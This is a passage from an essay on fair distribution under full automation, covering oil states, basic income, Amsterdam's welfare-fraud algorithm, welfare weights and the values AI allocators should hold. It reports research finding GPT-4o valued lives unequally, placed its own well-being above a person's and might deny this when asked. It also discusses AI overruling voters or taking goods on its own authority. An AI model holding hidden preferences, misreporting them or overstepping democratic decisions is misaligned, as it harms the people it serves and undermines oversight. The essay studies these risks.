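The move from lost incentives to neglect is the weakest part of the argument, because people also act from habit, sympathy and principle. Drago himself said on the Limitless Podcast that losing the incentive wouldn't guarantee neglect. Governments already spend a great deal on people who bring in little money. A woman of 85 who will never work or fight again still receives her pension every month. However, she can vote, and younger workers protect pensions because they expect to grow old, whereas the owners don't expect to join the 95.

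### What happened in states that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare the future with states that earn their money from oil or minerals and so don't depend on taxing their citizens. Many of these states treat their people badly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

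But there are exceptions. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes one from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each lived under one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

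Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers spend on welfare to stay in power when they face a credible threat of revolt, and keep the money when they feel safe. If that is right, Oman's example offers the 95 little reassurance, because an owner with machine guards has nothing to fear from them.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, long before anyone found the oil. Other research that Drago and Laine cite similarly found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

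Alaska's voters created a permanent fund for oil money in 1976, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend with no work requirement. The state has had no income tax since 1980, so for decades it has paid people without taxing their wages. The dividend is popular and cutting it is politically risky, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, which left each recipient with $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment.

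None of these places is a full test, because oil doesn't replace workers. Norway still needed nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, and oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. Even the worst oil dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to shoot their own relatives. Full automation would remove even that dependence, so the record of oil states probably understates the danger. Norway and Alaska do suggest that it matters a great deal whether democratic institutions are in place before the wealth arrives.

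### An income that someone can stop

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025) that people with jobs are more secure because others depend on them. If a society disconnects people from the economy and just gives them money, she writes, it makes them expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants". Anyone who later decides that the society can't afford to keep everyone alive "can just cut off the spigot". She would rather raise the minimum wage and improve working conditions.

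Alaska's halved dividend supports her worry, although nobody there starved. But her remedy works only while employers need workers. A minimum wage of 12 units would not protect a woman whose labour is worth 1, because an owner would use a machine instead. The jobs guarantee that many Americans prefer has the same weakness, because a job gives security only when somebody needs the work done. If the government pays the woman to sweep streets that are already clean, it can stop paying her as easily as it could stop a basic income.

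### Votes, constitutions, shares and conscience

The 95 have 95 of the 100 votes, which ought to be enough to pass any tax they can agree on. Jacobs (2026) reports in *What is Work For?* that automation has historically gone along with rising support for right-wing anti-establishment parties, even where welfare payments were available. These parties often don't want to expand welfare. Part of the reason people support them may be that money doesn't replace everything they lose with a job. In Jacobs's survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, only about a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay, and a fifth said they would keep working even if offered up to 120% of their salary to stop. The 95 might therefore vote for a party that promises to bring the jobs back, and end up without the jobs or the floor.

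Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind countries that don't. This would be a serious problem for equal shares but much less of one for a fixed floor, which costs 6% of output now and would cost 3% if output doubled.

Enforcing the result of an election is the harder problem. Today a president who loses and refuses to leave needs soldiers and officials to go along with him. If machines do those jobs, enforcement depends largely on whose orders the machines follow. A vote for the floor would have little effect if the five owners controlled the police.

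A constitution can make the floor harder to abolish, particularly if it protects the payment itself as well as the fund behind it. It relies on others to enforce it, so machine police pose the same problem here. But it helps against ordinary politics, such as a governor cutting the payment to balance a budget, and most threats are probably of that kind.

Spreading ownership before automation, as the proposals for public funds and capital accounts would do, would give the 95 property instead of a benefit. If all output went to shareholders, the 95 would need only 5.7% of the shares between them to receive 12 units each. An owner who wanted to take those shares would have to attack the property rights that protect her own fortune. But the other owners could still vote to reinvest all the profits and pay no dividend, so the 95 would need more than half of the votes to be safe from that. They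 would also need rules against selling their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply.

All these protections are easiest to win before automation, while the owners still need the 95. Once machines do everything, people can only defend the protections they already have.

The last protection is the owners' morality, which pessimists tend to underrate. Any one of the five could feed all 95 and still be enormously rich, so the 95 will starve only if all five refuse. If each owner independently has an even chance of being willing, the chance that none is willing is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But their heirs must be willing too, and over ten generations with the same odds, the chance that at least one generation has no willing owner is about 27%. The real figure could be higher, since the owners will probably share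 a culture, and competition would punish the generous ones, as in Mohseni's model. Education may not help. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, more educated Americans accepted more inequality, though more educated Norwegians did not.

Conscience therefore protects people well for a few years but poorly over centuries. The best arrangement would probably combine widely held shares, a constitutional right to the payment and human control over the machines that enforce it, so that anyone who wanted to cut off the 95 would have to defeat all three.

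### What power can and cannot show about justice

Suppose the pessimists are right, and the owners, protected by machine guards, let the 95 starve. Except on the mutual-advantage view, the 95 could still have a claim, in which case the owners would be getting away with an injustice.

Surveys can't settle what people are owed either. If they could, the loser of a lottery would have a stronger claim in Oslo than in Chicago. But public opinion affects whether people get what they are owed, and moral arguments can affect opinion. In a later version of their paper, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden report that 73% of Americans and 68% of Norwegians said their view of fairness was very or moderately important to how they vote.

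Owners who could easily pay but would rather not can't appeal to the principle that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do. That principle excuses people who can't pay, such as bankrupts.

Who holds power affects what it takes to honour a claim. The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a right to something includes a justified demand that society guarantee it against standard threats. If he is correct, a woman who receives her 12 units every month only because an owner hasn't yet cancelled them is also owed courts, votes or shares that would stop him from cancelling them.

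Kulveit and colleagues describe the hardest case, in which no person decides to abandon the 95. The machines gradually come to control themselves, and food production stops because nothing in the economy rewards it. If the machines can't understand or follow a moral rule, they do no wrong. The wrongdoers would be the people who could see this coming, still had the power to stop it, and let it happen.

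## Values for AI systems that help decide who gets what

If machines can follow a moral rule, somebody has to choose the rule, and the choice matters most for machines that help divide the goods. A system might apply rules that people have made, such as by checking whether a woman has received her 12 units this year. It might advise the people who make the rules, as when a minister asks how high the floor should be. Or it might control the goods and allocate them itself. A caseworker or a court can correct a mistake in applying the rules, and a minister can reject bad advice, but if the system controls the goods, there may be nobody who can overrule it.

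### A welfare office that tried to be fair

Amsterdam tried to give an algorithm the first and most modest of these jobs. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to do the first screening, in the hope of investigating fewer people and catching more real errors.

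The city took unusual care with the design and use of the model. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third made the final decision. The city also consulted a 15-member advisory council that included benefit recipients. The council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment should stop, but the city went ahead.

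The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version, and they show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
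| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If two groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure will widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

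The city's data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In 2023 they ran the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking the right ones. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to using caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they were also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

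Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected to the aim as well as the results. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a system could use much of the same data, but it would treat poor residents as people the city might owe money rather than as possible cheats.

Paying everyone would require much less screening. An office that pays the floor to all 100 people needs to know only who is alive and whom it has already paid. If payment depended on contribution, the office would need a system like Smart Check to score people's usefulness, and anyone it wrongly scored as useless could go hungry.

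### What a formula assumes about people

A system that advises on policy or allocates goods needs some way to compare outcomes. Economists often have an imaginary planner choose the division that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁ × ln(c₁) + w₂ × ln(c₂) + … + w₁₀₀ × ln(c₁₀₀)

Here c is what each person consumes and w is the weight the planner gives that person. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as c grows, so an extra unit adds more to the total if it goes to someone who has little. A small increase in a person's consumption adds w/c per unit. The planner can therefore raise the total by moving units to whoever has the highest w/c, until w/c is the same for everyone. Each person's share of the goods then equals her share of the weights.

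With equal weights, everyone in the 100-person society gets 200 units. But suppose an engineer wants to stay out of moral disputes and tells the system to copy the market, where an owner receives 4,000 units and a labourer earns 1. The only weights that reproduce this result give a labourer 1/4,000 of an owner's weight. The engineer never entered that number and may sincerely believe that copying the market involves no judgment about what people are worth.

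Economists call these Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of this kind. Some economic models of climate change have used them so that the optimal policy would not include huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

The weights greatly affect particular decisions. Moving 11 units from an owner to a labourer would raise her from 1 unit to the 12 that a decent life requires. Her gain is about 900 times the owner's loss with equal weights, but with market weights the owner's loss is more than four times her gain, so the system does not make the transfer. "Owners take all" requires an even more extreme assumption, that the 95 have a weight of exactly zero. The planner will give something to anyone with a positive weight, because ln(c) falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

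In a forecast, market weights describe how an economy behaves and aren't a judgement about anyone's worth. But if a system uses the same weights to decide who eats, they have the effect of such a judgement, whatever the designer intended.

Market prices may also become a worse guide to what is good for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that AI can shape people's wants as well as satisfy them. A system that persuaded the 95 to want cheap entertainment instead of land could report that it had given them what they wanted.

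This kind of hidden assumption also occurs outside markets. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, warn that if designers don't state what they mean by justice, "some conception fills the gap by default". They consider COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges whether an offender will reoffend. A designer who thought justice meant market exchange would build a system that put a price on release, as bail already does, while one who thought it meant meeting needs would look at how detention affects a person's job and home.

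In computer science, the default may well be to add up everyone's welfare. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 works on ethical principles in computing and found that utilitarianism received much more attention than principles such as "do no harm". A minister who asks an AI adviser for "the best" tax should therefore ask which weights it used and what it would recommend with different ones.

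### Equal weights, floors and rights

A designer who rejects market weights could give everyone the same weight, guarantee a floor and apply weights only above it, or let rights limit what any sum may recommend. The last two can be combined with market weights, which shows how much protection they add:

| Rule for dividing the 20,000 units | Each of the 95 | Each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Market weights | about 1 | about 3,981 |
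| Equal weights | 200 | 200 |
| 12 for everyone, then market weights for the rest | about 13 | about 3,754 |
| Market weights, but everyone has a right to at least 12 | 12 | 3,772 |

Equal weights are the simplest way to treat people as equals, but this formula counts only consumption. A man who needs treatment that costs 1,000 units gets 200, like everyone else, and may die. The designer could give him a larger weight, but would then have to decide how much each illness counts. The owners will also complain that the formula ignores how anyone came to own the machines.

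A floor protects the 95 even if the designer gets the weights badly wrong. Ruan similarly argues that there are critical thresholds below which gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss. Besides leaving open how much is enough, a guaranteed floor doesn't settle who should go short when there isn't enough for everyone. If a breakdown cut output to 1,000 units, for example, the 100 people couldn't all get 12 units each. A floor also does little to share growth. If market weights apply above it and the machines produce another 1,000 units, the 95 will together get fewer than 5 of them.

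*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes the third approach, a two-stage test that nobody has yet tried out. The first stage excludes any use of AI that fails to respect minimum rights, however well it scores otherwise. The second compares the options that remain. These rights can cover how a system treats people as well as what they receive. For example, they could forbid the system from stopping a woman's payments before she has had a chance to object.

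Risk makes absolute limits hard to apply. Any payment system might fail to pay somebody, so if the first stage excludes every option with that risk, it excludes all of them. If it allows a chance of one in a million, someone has to decide why that is acceptable and one in a thousand isn't, which brings back the weighing that rights were supposed to prevent.

Courts already handle this difficulty by asking whether a risk is reasonable, so it isn't a reason to give up on rights. Limits of this kind can also be combined with either of the other rules. For example, a system could first exclude any option that would starve people or deny them a hearing, then choose among the rest by giving everyone's interests equal weight.

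### What models favour when asked

Language models may already favour some people over others without anyone having decided how much each person should count. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They then gave each event the score that best fitted the model's choices.

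To find out how a model values different groups, they varied the numbers involved and fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

for each group, where N is, for example, the number of lives. If ten lives in one country score the same as one life in another, the exchange rate is ten to one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

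A preference for some lives over others would be alarming in a system that rations medicine. The larger models were consistent, contradicting themselves in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of choices, so the result isn't just noise. But it is weak evidence about what a model would do in a job, because a one-letter answer has no consequences for anyone. The question also asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred, so the model may have been guessing at the background to each event rather than comparing the value of the people in it. When the researchers let models answer in their own words, the largest ones picked the option with their highest score only a little more than 60% of the time.

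The study also compared nationalities and named individuals, not people who produce a lot with people who produce nothing. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and we can't tell from GPT-4o's exchange rates whether they are more or less fair.

Smart Check is a reason to be cautious about any such test. The city used real applications to test the model it planned to use, and the bias still changed direction a year later. A more useful test of a language model would have it do the actual work. Testers could give it a budget and 100 case files, some identical except for what the person earns, and see whom it pays. They would have to repeat the test after every update and keep checking once the system was in use.

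A model's politics may matter more than its exchange rates when it gives advice. Mazeika and colleagues had the models compare 150 policy proposals for the United States and found that most had very similar political values, in line with earlier reports that they lean left. More capable models had more similar values. Ten AI advisers with the same leaning could agree for the same bad reason, so a minister who consulted them might not learn that a question is open, as disagreement among human advisers would show.

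### Ways to choose the values

Contractualism, the view that acceptable rules are those everyone affected could agree to, offers one way to choose values for AI. Getting everyone to agree in person is rarely possible. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues have suggested that people use easier substitutes, such as following a familiar rule or imagining how a negotiation would go. They call this theory resource-rational contractualism, and an AI system could reason the same way.

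The system's conclusion would depend on the kind of negotiation it models. If the parties bargain with the power they have, the 95 have almost nothing to offer, and the system will conclude that the owners owe them nothing. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version of the theory based on impartial deliberation. This change is crucial for the 95, because impartial people would ask what each person could reasonably accept rather than what each could extract.

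Rawls's veil of ignorance is a way to make people impartial. Laura Weidinger and several colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested it in five experiments with 2,508 people, published in 2023. Participants played a game in which members of a group gathered wood, some in fields with far more trees than others. They chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either raising the group's total harvest or helping the worst-off member. People who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after they learned their position. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

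In the 100-person society, the choice behind the veil would be easier than in the game. Each person would have a 95% chance of not being an owner. The average is 200 units a head under all three options ("owners take all", the floor and equal shares), so a person who accepts the risk of starving doesn't get a higher average in return.

The experiments support using the veil to find out what people think is fair when they can't favour themselves. They don't prove that people should choose this way. An owner would object that the veil hides the fact that she owns the machines, which she thinks is the most important fact in the case. The participants were also dividing help in a game, where nobody had built or inherited a field.

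Another approach is to ask the public. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people who discuss an issue and then decide. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions it had not seen in training. However, language models played the citizens, which may be a good way to test the method but is no substitute for the consent of real people.

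People can also easily misjudge what others would say. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. People who didn't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted these systems, even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly.

Amsterdam did consult real recipients, and it dropped some variables, including age, on their advice. But the recipients had no power to stop the project, and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The 95 would be in a stronger position than Amsterdam's welfare recipients, because voting gives people more power than being consulted and the 95 are a large majority of the voters. This holds only if the machines carry out what they vote for.

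### What companies tell their models

Companies that build AI already write down how they want it to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these is a principle for dividing goods, though care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

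*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". Under this guidance, a model may point out consequences that people have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. It could tell a minister that market weights would leave 95 people destitute, then leave her to choose the division.

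OpenAI comes closer to addressing distribution in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". But it is arguing there for wide access to AI, which does not by itself provide people with food.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as more concerned with character and virtue. The January 2026 version of the constitution lists fairness, justice and equality among many values Claude should weigh, but gives no formula for dividing goods. It is more definite about power. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help any small group seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might refuse.

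That instruction could help the 95 more than a general commitment to fairness would. If the owners ordered machine police to ignore a vote for the floor, the police's refusal might be the only remaining check. But a model may not behave the way a company's statement says it should, and the company can rewrite the statement.

### Should machines have a view of their own?

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.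 At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human agency as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Mills also recalled a passage from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei about how people might live after AI has taken over most work. Amodei wrote that AI systems could hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on a judgement derived from human values. He offered this as one possible economy among others, not as a plan.

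Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He replied that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro reads this as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the work and analysis that people do now.

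In the economy the essay describes, machines would allocate shares as rewards. People would then have to earn their shares again, this time with a machine deciding what counts. One of the 95 might do well because a machine rates his poetry highly, while his neighbour gets nothing because it finds nothing in him to reward. A guaranteed minimum for everyone would remove the worst of this danger, but the rewards would then have to come out of what is left after the minimum.

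Evidence that machines crash less often than people is a persuasive reason to let them drive, because almost everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better. People who favour handing over more decisions often cite this example, but the argument doesn't extend to distribution, where people disagree about what to count. Even if a machine proved that it delivers 12 units to the right people on time more reliably than a human office does, no record of past performance could prove that 12 is the right number.

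It is not always clear which decisions are only tasks. Even screening welfare forms required Amsterdam to decide which mistakes to spread evenly. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said that questions such as what makes profiling justified are "where politics comes in".

Designers who want to leave distribution to voters must still build in at least a commitment to carry out legitimate votes, which is already a substantive value. Without that commitment, a machine with no view about distribution would obey whoever controls it, including owners who told it to ignore a vote for the floor.

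That commitment alone is not enough either. Suppose 60 of the 100 people vote to stop feeding the other 40. Today a court might strike down such a law, and officials might refuse to carry it out. If machines have replaced the officials and will do anything a majority votes for, the 40 will starve.

The case against giving machines broader convictions is also strong. A machine allowed to overrule any law it considers unjust can overrule voters who are right. Its values may also be distorted in ways that nobody notices until someone tests for them, as GPT-4o's were. A prejudiced model could harm everyone whose government uses it, while a prejudiced official can harm only the people who come to her office. Voters can also remove a government that sets the floor too low, but a model's values depend on the company that trains it.

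A reasonable compromise would be to build in a few narrow limits, mostly on what a machine refuses to do, and let people vote on everything else. If a machine refuses to cut off the 40, they keep the food they had, but if it takes the owners' goods on its own authority and gives everyone 200 units, it has taken over the role of government, even if equal shares are just.

Refusing isn't always neutral, however. If machine guards refuse to keep hungry people out of a granary, they have in effect decided who gets the grain. The limits on what AI systems will do therefore need public justification. Legislatures should set them, because people with a large stake in the result partly own the companies that train the models.

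### A minimum that rival views could share

One possible built-in limit is that a system must never rank people's basic standing by how much they produce. This rule would forbid a system from treating one person's life as worth less than another's because she earns less. A system would break the rule if it used market weights in any decision about who survives.

Supporters of very different theories could accept this rule. Those who base claims on need, equal status or common ownership already do. Supporters of fair reciprocity care about willingness to contribute, not output. Someone who thinks people deserve income in proportion to their contribution can agree that nobody may kill or neglect a person for being unproductive, because that view is about how income is shared. A libertarian bases shares on ownership, and thinks an heir who has never worked is as entitled to his property as an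 inventor is to hers. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally and might favour productive people only because their work helps others, but under full automation hardly anyone's work would.

The mutual-advantage view is the hardest to include, since it bases a person's standing on what others gain from dealing with them. But even a selfish owner has a reason to accept the rule. Her labour is worth no more than anyone else's, so a system that ranked everyone by output would put her at the bottom with the 95 non-owners. She might prefer a system that ranks people by what they own, but probably only the other four owners would agree.

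The rule should be worded to allow giving some people priority because others need their work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments vaccinated nurses early, partly because nurses were needed to treat everyone else. Giving nurses priority for their patients' sake didn't imply that a nurse's life is worth more than a pensioner's. Such decisions would be rare once machines do the nursing.

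Testers could check for violations by giving a system pairs of cases that differ only in what the person produces. This wouldn't catch every violation, because other facts can reveal what a person produces. Amsterdam similarly left postcodes out of its model because they can reveal a person's ethnic background. Testers would also need to look at whom the system helps and whom it turns away in practice.

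The rule's larger weakness is that it doesn't guarantee anyone a single unit. A system could regard all 100 people as equals and still enforce "owners take all", on the ground that the owners have legal title to everything. Protecting the 95 requires a second rule, such as one that forbids a system to help withhold the means of survival from people when providing for them would burden others very little. Most of the theories could also accept this rule, including Nye's version of libertarianism and Hume's duties of humanity. Gauthier would reject it, as would a strict follower of Nozick, who would say that the owners may do as they like with their property.

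Fewer people agree as the demands increase. Some people who would forbid a machine to help starve the 95 would not support a full 12 units, and many who support 12 would oppose 200. A designer who builds in equal shares therefore takes a side in a dispute that the 100 people have not settled. Building in the two rules instead leaves them alive and able to settle it.
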